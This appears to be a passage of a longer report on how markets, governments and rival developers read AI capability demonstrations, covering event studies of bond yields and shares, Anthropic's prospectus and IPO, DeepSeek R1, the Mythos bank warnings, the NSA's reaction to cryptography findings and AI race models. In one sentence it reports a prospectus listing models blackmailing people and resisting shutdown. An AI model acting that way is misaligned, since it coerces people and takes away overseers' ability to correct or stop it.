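Reporting standards help even outsiders who can't run a test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It asks developers to describe how they built a test, how they elicited the model's best performance and how uncertain the result is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published draft guidance on running and reporting benchmarks in January 2026. AGMAI's recommendations go further by asking for failures to be reported too.

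These standards are all voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for new frontier models. The summaries must state how much outside evaluators were involved, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

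## What investors infer

Investors can trade within seconds of an announcement and seldom wait for an auditor's report or a Lean proof. Market prices are therefore an early record of how people with money at stake judged the announcement. This record is hard to interpret because prices move every day for other reasons, and because investors learn about more than a model's ability from a release.

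### How an event study works

An event study, the method that shareholders' experts use in court, starts with a list of dates when news arrived. The researcher estimates normal price movements from ordinary days. Suppose a software company's shares usually move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. On the day an AI developer launches a competing product, the market falls 1% and the shares fall 5%. The market accounts for 1.2 points of that fall, and the remaining 3.8 points, called the abnormal return, may be due to the launch.

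An unusual share price move after a single demonstration may be due to luck. If a company's shares typically stray from their expected movement by 2% a day (one standard deviation), they will stray by 3.8% or more on roughly 14 trading days a year by chance. Averaging over many events helps because unrelated news tends to cancel out. With 30 events, the standard deviation of the average falls from 2% to under 0.4%.

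The researcher also has to choose how many days around each event to include. A longer window catches leaks and slow reactions but lets in more unrelated news. Over 61 trading days the same shares would typically stray by about 16%, and averaging 30 events would reduce that only to about 3%.

Share prices react only to surprises. Suppose a successful release would make a company worth 10% more than a failed one, and investors are already 90% sure of success. The shares will rise by only about 1% if the release succeeds, but fall by about 8% if it fails. A small reaction to an impressive demonstration may therefore mean that investors expected it.

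Researchers can account for other news by adding measures of it to their estimates or by dropping dates that coincide with a big event. They can also repeat the analysis on thousands of sets of random dates. If those sets rarely produce a movement as large as the one on the real dates, chance is a poor explanation.

### Bond yields and closed models

Two of the three main studies of AI releases look at US government bonds. A share price depends both on the profits investors expect and on how much they value future money compared with money now. A government bond pays fixed amounts, so its price mostly reflects how much investors value future money. They would have less reason to save if they expected AI to make everyone much richer, and no reason to save if they expected it to kill everyone. Either expectation would lower bond prices and so raise yields (a bond's yield is the annual return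 to someone who buys it at today's price).

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi studied bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Compared with their level 30 trading days before a release, yields fell on average by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks afterward. A fall of that size raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 20 years by about 2%.

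The 61-day windows overlap heavily because 16 of the 30 dates were in 2025, and the windows total 1,830 days in a period with only about 800 trading days. The main analysis handles this by adding up the effects of all the releases whose windows include a given day. It assumes that every release has the same effect, but GPT-4 and Grok 1.5 are unlikely to have had the same effect.

Andrews and Farboodi then compared their results with 5,000 sets of random dates. After allowing for the many kinds of bond they tested, they found that random dates would produce a movement this large about 4% of the time with 15 trading days on each side of a release, and 13% of the time with 30. A second test, which keeps the release dates and shifts the bond data in time, gives 8% and 15%. The evidence for a fall is therefore decent in the weeks closest to a release and weaker over the longer window.

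The result is clearer for releases that forecasters took as a sign of faster AI progress. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17. Falls that large occurred around random dates less than 1% of the time in the shorter window and 4% of the time in the longer one. Investors and forecasters were apparently reacting to some of the same news, but that news may not have been the release itself, because both measures cover at least six weeks.

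Dropping any one date changes the result little, even March 14, 2023, when the releases came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Dropping certain sets of two or three dates leaves the direction the same but makes the result statistically insignificant.

### Open models and the opposite result

The developers in that study keep their flagship models closed, so customers can use them only through a service. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) extended an earlier version of the study to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its sample had 24 closed releases and 23 open ones, from developers such as Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

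Long-term yields fell by about ten basis points around the median closed release and rose by about ten around the median open one, over a window of 15 trading days on each side. When Björkegren pooled the two groups, the effect was close to zero. A regression that allows for overlapping windows gave somewhat larger effects for 30-year bonds, with yields falling by 13 to 18 basis points for closed releases and rising by 11 to 15 for open ones.

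The evidence for the rise is weaker than the evidence for the gap between the two groups, because in several tests the rise was hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields. Björkegren also tried dividing the releases by the model's Chatbot Arena score, its distance behind the best model, the change in forecasts and, for open models, whether the developer was Chinese. None of these made a consistent difference. Trying five divisions of a small sample makes it more likely that one will look important by luck. But the gap for 30-year bonds was significant at the 1% level, and five independent tries would produce a gap that significant by luck only about 5% of the time.

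Björkegren found no meaningful difference in how yields moved between releases that shifted forecasts earlier and those that shifted them later, which seems to conflict with the other study's finding about forecasters. But that comparison mixed open and closed models, whose effects may have canceled out. Among closed models alone, yields appeared to fall more when forecasts moved earlier, though the estimate was extremely imprecise.

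### Why good news about AI might lower yields

In the simplest economic model, a fall in yields means that investors expect slower growth in consumption or think an extreme outcome, in which money no longer matters because everyone is dead or has all they want, has become less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, to explain the fall in yields, the average release would have had to lower expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, those figures add up to about 1.5 and 2.9 points.

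Both explanations are hard to believe. A 1.5-point fall in growth would wipe out most of the annual growth in living standards that Americans are used to, and forecasters had taken most of these releases as signs of faster progress. A change in the chance of extreme outcomes cannot fully account for the price changes, because it would raise the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds in the same proportion, but ordinary long-term bonds gained more. Investors may also have been expecting lower inflation.

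Andrews and Farboodi discuss three other explanations, all of which allow yields to fall while investors become more optimistic about growth.

| Explanation | How good news about AI would lower yields | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven gains | Shareholders get richer, while people who rely on wages and safe bonds expect to be poorer and save more | Bond prices would have to depend mainly on people who gain little from AI |
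| More saving by the rich | Wealthy people gain most from AI and put some of the money into bonds | Companies also borrow to invest in AI, which pushes yields up |
| Safer government debt | Faster growth brings in more tax, so lending to the US government is less risky | The price of insurance against a US default showed no clear pattern |

None of these explains why yields did not rise when a release made forecasters expect slower progress. Such releases may have been only mildly disappointing. On another Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI would arrive before 2040, the probability rose by an average of half a point around the 13 "slower" releases and 1.3 points around the rest.

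The open-weight result fits the first two explanations fairly well. A closed model may concentrate profits in a few companies, while an open one gives many companies a reason to borrow and build on it, which would push yields up. But Björkegren accepts that the release dates might coincide with other market movements. Those movements would have to differ between open and closed releases to produce this result, which is unlikely but possible with so few dates.

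The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. According to Björkegren, the earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study implied that releases in 2023 and 2024 had together lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, when they averaged around 4.25%. If that is right, either some other force pushed yields up by a similar amount, or investors kept changing their minds between releases. The studies make it plausible that bond investors pay attention to AI, but they don't show whether those investors are hopeful or afraid.

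### Shares that rise with the use of AI

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, compared US companies' shares with activity on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. They measured weekly growth in the amount of text processed, the money spent and the number of users. They then estimated how closely each company's shares had followed that growth over the previous 13 weeks, and used the estimates to sort the companies into five groups of about 680.

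Their event study covers 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Over the five days after a release, the most exposed group beat the least exposed by 1.7%. After they adjusted for other traits that affect returns, such as company size and recent performance, the gap shrank to 0.9% and was only marginally significant. The reaction to 36 releases by other developers was weaker.

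Some of this gap would probably have appeared without the releases. In an average week, the most exposed shares beat the least exposed by 0.6%, or about 0.5% after the same adjustment. The difference was still 0.34% when the researchers left out every week with a release by one of the five developers. Unless the event study already allows for this, a release may have added only about 0.4 points to the adjusted return of an ordinary week. The two groups' returns had also begun to diverge before the releases. Early testers and leaks could explain this, but it could also be that developers tend to release models when AI is already in the news.

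The measure of exposure doesn't separate companies that sell AI from companies that AI threatens. AppLovin, whose software helps app developers advertise, has the highest exposure in the S&P 500, while AMD, which makes AI chips, has among the lowest. The study also reports a gap between two groups, and that gap can widen because one group rises or because the other falls.

An earlier study by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, which Borri and colleagues cite, instead measured companies' exposure to AI by how many of their tasks it could do. It found that after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the most exposed companies' shares gained about 5% relative to those of the least exposed. Investors apparently expected the most exposed companies, on average, to gain more from cheaper work than they lost to new competition.

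### Developers, suppliers and companies that may lose business

A demonstration can raise one company's value and lower another's. The developer's shares may rise because it now has more to sell, or fall if investors had hoped for better. Its suppliers may sell more chips, or fewer if the new model needs less computing. Companies whose work the model can now do may lose customers, or may use the model to cut their costs.

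Google's launch of Bard is the usual example of a developer damaging its own value. In an advertisement in February 2023, the chatbot wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8% on the day Reuters reported the mistake, reducing the company's market value by about $100 billion. Chatbots made such mistakes constantly, so investors could learn very little from the error itself. They may have read it as a sign of haste. They also had to consider Microsoft's launch of an AI search engine the day before and a Google presentation that morning, which many viewers found disappointing.

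An event study can show that the fall was unusual, but not how much each of these causes contributed to it. Andrews and Farboodi's study uses Google's announcement of Bard on February 6 as its event, so its window includes all of them. Whatever caused it, the fall was a poor guide to Google's prospects, since a Google model reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad little more than two years later.

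The evidence on suppliers is weak. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in Nvidia's shares around their 30 releases, although several leading developers use its chips. Investors may have expected the releases, or good and bad news for chipmakers may have canceled out. (Nvidia's sharp fall after DeepSeek released its R1 model is an exception.)

The steepest falls have been among companies that AI might displace. In early February 2026, Thomson Reuters shares fell about 16% in a day, and other legal publishers' shares also dropped sharply, after Anthropic released add-ons for its Cowork assistant, including one for legal work. Later that month, cybersecurity shares fell when Anthropic introduced a tool for finding flaws in code, and IBM lost about 13% in a day after Anthropic described how Claude could modernize programs written in COBOL, an old language still common on IBM's mainframes.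 Cybersecurity shares fell again after the Mythos leak in March, with further falls around the announcement in April.

These falls are an unreliable measure of Claude's ability. The legal add-on was largely a set of instructions for a model that customers could already use, and the more important news was probably that Anthropic intended to compete for the publishers' customers. IBM's fall came a day after a widely shared essay by Citrini Research, which imagined AI causing mass unemployment. A cybersecurity company can gain as well as lose from a model that finds flaws, and CrowdStrike, whose shares fell, became a launch partner in Project Glasswing.

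These cases are also memorable because prices moved. Anthropic made many announcements in the same months that had no obvious effect on any company's share price, so a study of only the days with large moves would overstate the average effect. A fair test would start from a full list of announcements, compiled without looking at prices. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, uses event studies on disclosures about what AI agents can do, but calls the exercise intentionally exploratory.

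Some companies belong to several groups at once. Google competes with Anthropic, owns part of it and supplies it with computing power. A strong demonstration by Anthropic could therefore raise or lower Alphabet's share price, and a small change might be the net result of two large, opposing effects.

### Anthropic's prospectus and first day of trading

Anthropic had no listed shares until November 2026, so researchers could not measure how stock market investors valued it from day to day. Its prospectus, published on October 26, described the company's capabilities to investors differently from a launch page. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, identifies the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this.

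Anthropic also told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report in The Register that the dangers listed included models blackmailing people and resisting shutdown. The risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

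A prospectus is a poor test of some critics' view that Anthropic's warnings are marketing. Buyers can sue over false statements or important omissions, so a company's lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of. The same liability makes factual claims in a prospectus more believable than claims on a launch page, but it does little to make the plan for self-improving AI more likely to work. Unlike those critics, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic was playing down the danger to sound like a normal company.

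The accounts were also easy to misread. Anthropic reported a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Tsai quotes The Register's explanation that $72.4 billion of this was an accounting adjustment for the company's rising valuation, so a higher valuation made the reported loss larger.

Anthropic's sales were more informative about how customers compared the models. Revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter, up 45% from the second, which was a slowdown for the company. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to complaints about several Claude models and to OpenAI's impressive Astra. Anthropic's value on prediction markets fell only about 4% on the news, because people already knew that its models had been doing poorly.

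Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. They passed $111 when trading began on November 19 but soon fell to around $97, according to *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that US share indexes hit seven-month lows the same day. The company was worth $1.3 trillion at the close, according to *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026).

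The 17% rise is weak evidence about Claude. Banks usually price new shares somewhat cheaply, and US listings since 1980 have gained an average of just under a fifth on their first day. The valuation was well below the $2 trillion some had expected, but investors had worries besides the quality of Anthropic's models. Tangermann mentions the debt that companies were taking on to build data centers and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive the week before.

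Levent Alpöge released the Riemann proof on Anthropic's second day of trading. Researchers doing an event study would have only one earlier day to estimate how the shares normally move. They could use similar companies instead, but no listed company is very similar to Anthropic. SpaceX, for example, makes much of its money from rockets and satellites.

### What else investors learn from a release

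Investors learn about price, access and timing from a release, as well as capability. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, people had known for two months roughly what a model of that class could do. The news was that the public could now use one, at 40% of the April price and sooner than many had expected. Measuring investors' reaction over even one week would also capture their response to the export controls that followed.

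All three studies use release dates, which often differ from the dates of the demonstrations. Andrews and Farboodi's list includes neither OpenAI's announcement of o3 in December 2024 nor the model's release in April 2025. The closest entry is the smaller o3-mini, released on January 31, 2025. The studies' market data end by March 2026, so they do not cover Mythos Preview or the mathematical proofs that followed.

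Comparing different kinds of announcement would help to separate investors' reactions to capability from their reactions to other news. For example, a study could compare how shares respond to a proof from an internal model, which demonstrates capability but offers nothing to buy, and to a price cut on an existing model, which demonstrates no new capability. If investors care mainly about capability, shares should react more to the proof. OpenAI and Anthropic published plenty of proofs in the autumn of 2026, but so close together that most of the periods used to measure share reactions would overlap.

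## What governments infer

Governments move more slowly than markets, and a country publishes a national AI plan perhaps once a decade, which is too rarely for an event study. Officials may also have spent a year drafting a policy that comes out a few weeks after a demonstration, so judging whether the demonstration mattered requires knowing what they were already planning.

### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

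In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Less than two months later China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth a trillion yuan (about $150 billion). In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China, called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment." The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957 had shocked the United States into spending far more on science.

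Some direct evidence supports the comparison with Sputnik. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI told The New York Times in 2017 that Lee Sedol's defeat the year before had deeply affected politicians. Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese military, found that the army held high-level seminars on the match. The seminars are stronger evidence than the professors' account, because academics hoping for bigger budgets had reason to favor the Sputnik comparison.

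China's government was planning for AI before AlphaGo played in Seoul in March 2016. In July 2015 the State Council made AI one of 11 priorities in its "Internet Plus" policy. The five-year plan that China's legislature approved the day after the last game also mentioned AI, and officials must have written most of it before the match. In October 2016 the Obama administration published reports on AI policy, which gave Chinese planners another reason to act.

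The 15 large state research projects that China announced in mid-2016, a few months after AlphaGo's match in Seoul, did not include a separate one for AI. The science ministry added one in February 2017. So the match did not change China's priorities immediately, but AI rose quickly among them over the following year. China would probably have had a national AI plan anyway, but AlphaGo probably made the plan earlier and more ambitious.

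The games against Ke came too late to have much influence on a plan published that July, but they did show that officials were sensitive about the subject. Chinese websites dropped their live coverage of the match, apparently on official instructions. The government, which was about to spend heavily on AI, seems not to have wanted its citizens to watch an American company win.

### DeepSeek R1 and the $6 million figure

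Americans borrowed the Sputnik comparison in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. Anyone could download R1, so outsiders confirmed its ability within days. The alarm was caused by R1's cost, which they could not check by downloading it.

The figure of about $6 million that circulated was for V3, the earlier model on which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek published it in December 2024, multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The company said this covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the price of the chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost well over $1 billion. In September 2025 DeepSeek disclosed that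 turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000 in computing alone.

On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, more than any US company had ever lost in a day. DeepSeek's cost figure had been public for a month, but its app had since reached the top of Apple's download chart and become widely discussed.

President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry the same day, and said cheaper AI would be good. Others in Washington drew opposite conclusions from it about the export controls that limit which chips China can buy.

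Some people concluded from DeepSeek's models that US export controls on chips had failed, because they had pushed Chinese engineers to do more with less. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025. Others concluded that the controls needed tightening. Howard Lutnick, then awaiting confirmation as commerce secretary, told senators that DeepSeek had found ways around them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing trend in efficiency, and that the controls mattered more than ever. Both chief executives had a commercial interest in their conclusions, since Huang wanted to sell chips to China and Amodei competes with DeepSeek.

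R1 could not settle the argument over export controls. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 controls and that the US government banned from sale to China in October 2023. At most, the model showed that the first version of the controls had gaps. It was too early to tell how well the stricter version worked, since Chinese companies were still using chips they had bought before it took effect.

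In April 2025, after R1's release, the Trump administration restricted exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China, but it reversed that decision in July amid trade talks. Two other measures sometimes described as responses to R1 began before its release. The Biden administration issued its worldwide chip rules a week earlier, and the Stargate data-center project, which Trump announced the day after the release, had been in preparation for months.

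The clearest effects were smaller and came from other governments. Italy's privacy regulator blocked the DeepSeek app, and Australia and Taiwan barred it from official devices. They would have had little reason to restrict the app if few people had used it.

### Mythos and the banks

On April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of several large banks that such models could help attackers break into their systems. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended. JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend, but his bank probably needed the warning least because it was a launch partner in Project Glasswing.

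The public announcement is very unlikely to have caused a meeting held the same day. RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*, a Reuters story, cites a source who said that Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the release. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concluded in *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) that the meeting was "undoubtedly a reflection of those discussions". A private briefing is the most likely cause, but "undoubtedly" is a little too strong because the March leak had already shown officials and the public roughly what was coming.

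Regulators worried about cyberattacks long before Mythos and already made banks hold some capital against them. Sullivan & Cromwell advised its clients to patch software faster, check their suppliers, limit access and improve detection, and acknowledged that none of this was new. So even without Mythos, officials would have kept telling banks to do these things, but Bessent and Powell would probably not have called in the bank chiefs that week.

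The Bank of Canada met Canada's main lenders on April 10, and the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting with banks and insurers. Both may have been reacting to the Washington meeting as much as to the model. If so, one company's briefing prompted action in three countries, and the later meetings are not independent evidence that the danger was real. British officials had some evidence of their own, because the government's AI Security Institute had tested the model.

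Officials and Anthropic gave different accounts of the decision to withhold Mythos. Bloomberg reports that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of Anthropic "agreeing to hold back the public release" until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own idea, and the leaked draft supports that account because it already proposed giving defenders early access.

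This difference may help explain the quarrel in June, when the government imposed export controls three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. A senior official said Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the model's vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). The government was plainly responding to the release, though two months of warnings from Anthropic had probably made officials quicker to act.

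### The cryptography findings

The most recent case began almost entirely in private. Since the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. They also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

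On December 2 the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to switch faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attack by quantum computers. The agency and two other federal bodies said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The next day The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography.

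In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, the two companies said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. They did not announce a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

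Even so, there probably was a pause. Two people told Reuters that all three companies had stopped such work at the NSA's request (republished in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One said that Anthropic had been waiting since October and that Google's research had stopped in November. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. Neither company had to mention a pause for its statement to be true, and both had reasons not to publicize one.

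The switch to post-quantum methods was already under way before the AI findings. The Information's *NSA Advises Immediate Switch to Post-Quantum Cryptography After AI Findings* dates its start to around 2016. An executive order earlier in 2026 had already moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, and new national security purchases had to meet the new standards from January 1, 30 days after the NSA's advisory. The findings seem to have affected the timing, since the NSA published its warning sooner than even the companies expected. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. But without the briefings, the NSA would have had much less reason to ask for the pause.

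Outsiders can check almost none of this. The companies are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't tell how promptly they reported them. The same week, Anthropic published papers that weaken the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. The company said its method posed no practical threat but left it "somewhat less confident" in the standards over the long run. Officials were therefore urging people to move quickly to standards that had just become slightly less reassuring. That is still sensible advice if the older methods are weaker, but the public has to rely on the government's word that they are.

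### Caution, urgency and who is ahead

A demonstration can persuade officials to slow something down or to spend money on keeping up. In these four cases, the response depended a good deal on whose model it was. AlphaGo was harmless and foreign to China, which responded with a spending plan. R1 was foreign to the United States, where people argued mostly about how to stay ahead of it. Mythos and the cryptography findings came from American companies and pointed to specific dangers, so American officials tried to control who could use them. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and R1 also drew some caution.

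The two responses can also come from the same worry. Intelligence officials feared China might steal the cryptography research, VandeHei reports, so they had both competitive and protective reasons to ask for a pause. The pause may nevertheless cost the United States some of its lead. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had put the gap at about seven months, which makes the same delay look much less serious.

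Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that restrictions on the research would fail because foreign companies would do the work instead. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. He is surely right in the long run. A short pause could still help if it gives people time to replace the weakest systems before anyone publishes an attack, but that depends on how far behind the foreign companies are.

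Anthropic has used Mythos to argue for both caution and speed. In April it withheld the model so that defenders could prepare. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) called Mythos Preview a "wake-up call" and urged the government to tighten chip controls and secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. The two positions are compatible, and Anthropic connects them by arguing that a close race would pressure companies and governments to skip safety work. But an official who remembers only the first position could want almost the opposite policies from one who remembers only the second.

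### Why officials may prefer a private briefing

A company chooses what to show in public, but in private officials can ask about failures, see work that would be dangerous to publish and, most usefully, test the model themselves. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. An agency with its own code-breakers will probably catch a company that exaggerates. Knowingly lying to federal officials about something important is also a crime, and the government can punish a company in other ways, as it did with Anthropic in June.

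A briefing that stays private also brings no publicity. The companies kept quiet about the cryptography findings for months, including the weeks when Anthropic was selling its shares to the public. Their silence makes the findings more believable than findings announced in the ordinary way, though it was not entirely their choice, because they were consulting the government about what to disclose.

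These advantages depend on whether officials can check what they hear. IAPS noted that most evaluations of AI hacking ability, including those of Mythos, relied mainly on the developers' own reports, and it called for more federal testing. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency able to test the top models properly. For an economic official who cannot run such tests, a private briefing is like a sales presentation, with better access to the speaker but no rival or skeptical academic present to object. When that official then warns a bank, the bank may mistake the developer's claim for independent confirmation because it comes from the government.

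Crawford and Sobel found that talk conveys more when both sides want similar things, which suggests which parts of a developer's briefing to believe. The developer and the NSA both want to find flaws before foreign spies do, so officials can give some weight to the developer's account of what its model found. Their interests differ much more over who should regulate AI and how, so officials should discount what the developer says about regulation.

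### What the companies want from governments

Anthropic and OpenAI say they brief governments so that defenders have time to act. In their joint statement, they also said that they test their models' cryptographic skill to learn what the models can do before releasing them, and that they had urged the government to move "responsibly and quickly". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work, which he called a "huge national security issue".

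AI companies also have a lot to gain from impressing officials. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. By April 2026 the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with the military and military contractors. An appeals court declined to suspend the label in the week of the bank meeting. Anthropic therefore had an obvious reason to show officials that it was useful to national security. If that was the aim, it did not work quickly. The export controls came two months later, and Lutnick did not declare the company "back on the right side" until September (Curi, 2026, *Lutnick*).

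The evidence on regulation is stronger, because the companies have put their requests in writing. Besides tighter chip controls, Anthropic wants action against distillation, or training a model on the output of a better one. Both would hurt Chinese developers whose cheap models compete with Claude. AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law to let them slow down development together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration dismissed this request as an attempt to protect themselves from competition. Officials can evidently distrust a company's proposals even when they take its warning seriously.

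The cryptography briefings may hurt the companies more than they help. According to Geo News, the NSA is considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, limits on what customers can do with commercial models, and first access for itself to any significant finding. American AI companies would have to exclude their many foreign employees from key research unless they got exemptions. Some foreign cryptographers could even lose access to their own results. A company that wanted only contracts and friendly rules is unlikely to have invited this, unless it badly misjudged how the NSA would react.

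The NSA also has its own interests, because it both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. A weakness that nobody else knows about helps the agency break in until the weakness is fixed. Seeing the companies' findings first would let the agency decide which weaknesses to repair quickly and which to use for a while.

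## What rivals infer and whether it makes the race more dangerous

Rival developers get no private briefings, so they judge one another mostly by what each shows the public. A developer that thinks a competitor is close may hurry and skip safety work. One that thinks it is hopelessly behind may ease off or take bigger risks to catch up. Economists and political scientists have worked out when each reaction makes sense, but there is much less evidence about what AI companies do.

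### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several developers racing to build the first powerful AI. Each has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety, and the top performer wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" toward that rival. With enmity 0, it doesn't care which of them succeeds, and with enmity 1, it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

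Suppose two developers know each other's capability. The capability gap between them is *d*, the enmity is *e* and the leader's safety is *s*. To overtake, the laggard has to set its own safety just below *s* − *d*, so winning is worth about *s* − *d* to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when *s* = *d*/*e*. If the leader is any more careful than that, the laggard will cut its own precautions and overtake. To stay ahead, the leader can therefore set its safety no higher than *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

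With enmity 1, a gap of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2, and the race ends in disaster 80% of the time. A gap of 0.8 lowers the risk to 20%. Reducing enmity to 0.5 lowers the risk to 60% for a gap of 0.2 and to zero for a gap of 0.8.

So in this model a demonstration is dangerous if it reveals a close race and reassuring if it reveals a wide gap. To see whether openness is harmful on average, Armstrong and colleagues drew each developer's capability at random between 0 and some maximum. A higher maximum means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two developers:

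| Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The paper's main finding is that information makes the race more dangerous, and ignorance is indeed safest in every row. But AI companies can hardly avoid knowing roughly how good their own models are, so the useful comparison for them is between the last two columns. Public knowledge is more dangerous when enmity is high and skill matters a lot, but safer in the bottom row, an exception that Armstrong and colleagues also point out.

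Making capabilities public changes which developers take risks. A developer that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if it is weak, so the winner will have cut corners only if both developers are weak. When capabilities are public, two strong developers will also cut corners if their capabilities are close.

More competitors make close races more common. With five developers instead of two, the 67% at the top right of the table rises to 83%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing an industry among more companies also shifts its resources toward speed.

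### How much a small lead is worth

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the top performer always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets luck affect who wins. Its measure of decisiveness is how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, 65% at 6, and 99% at 50.

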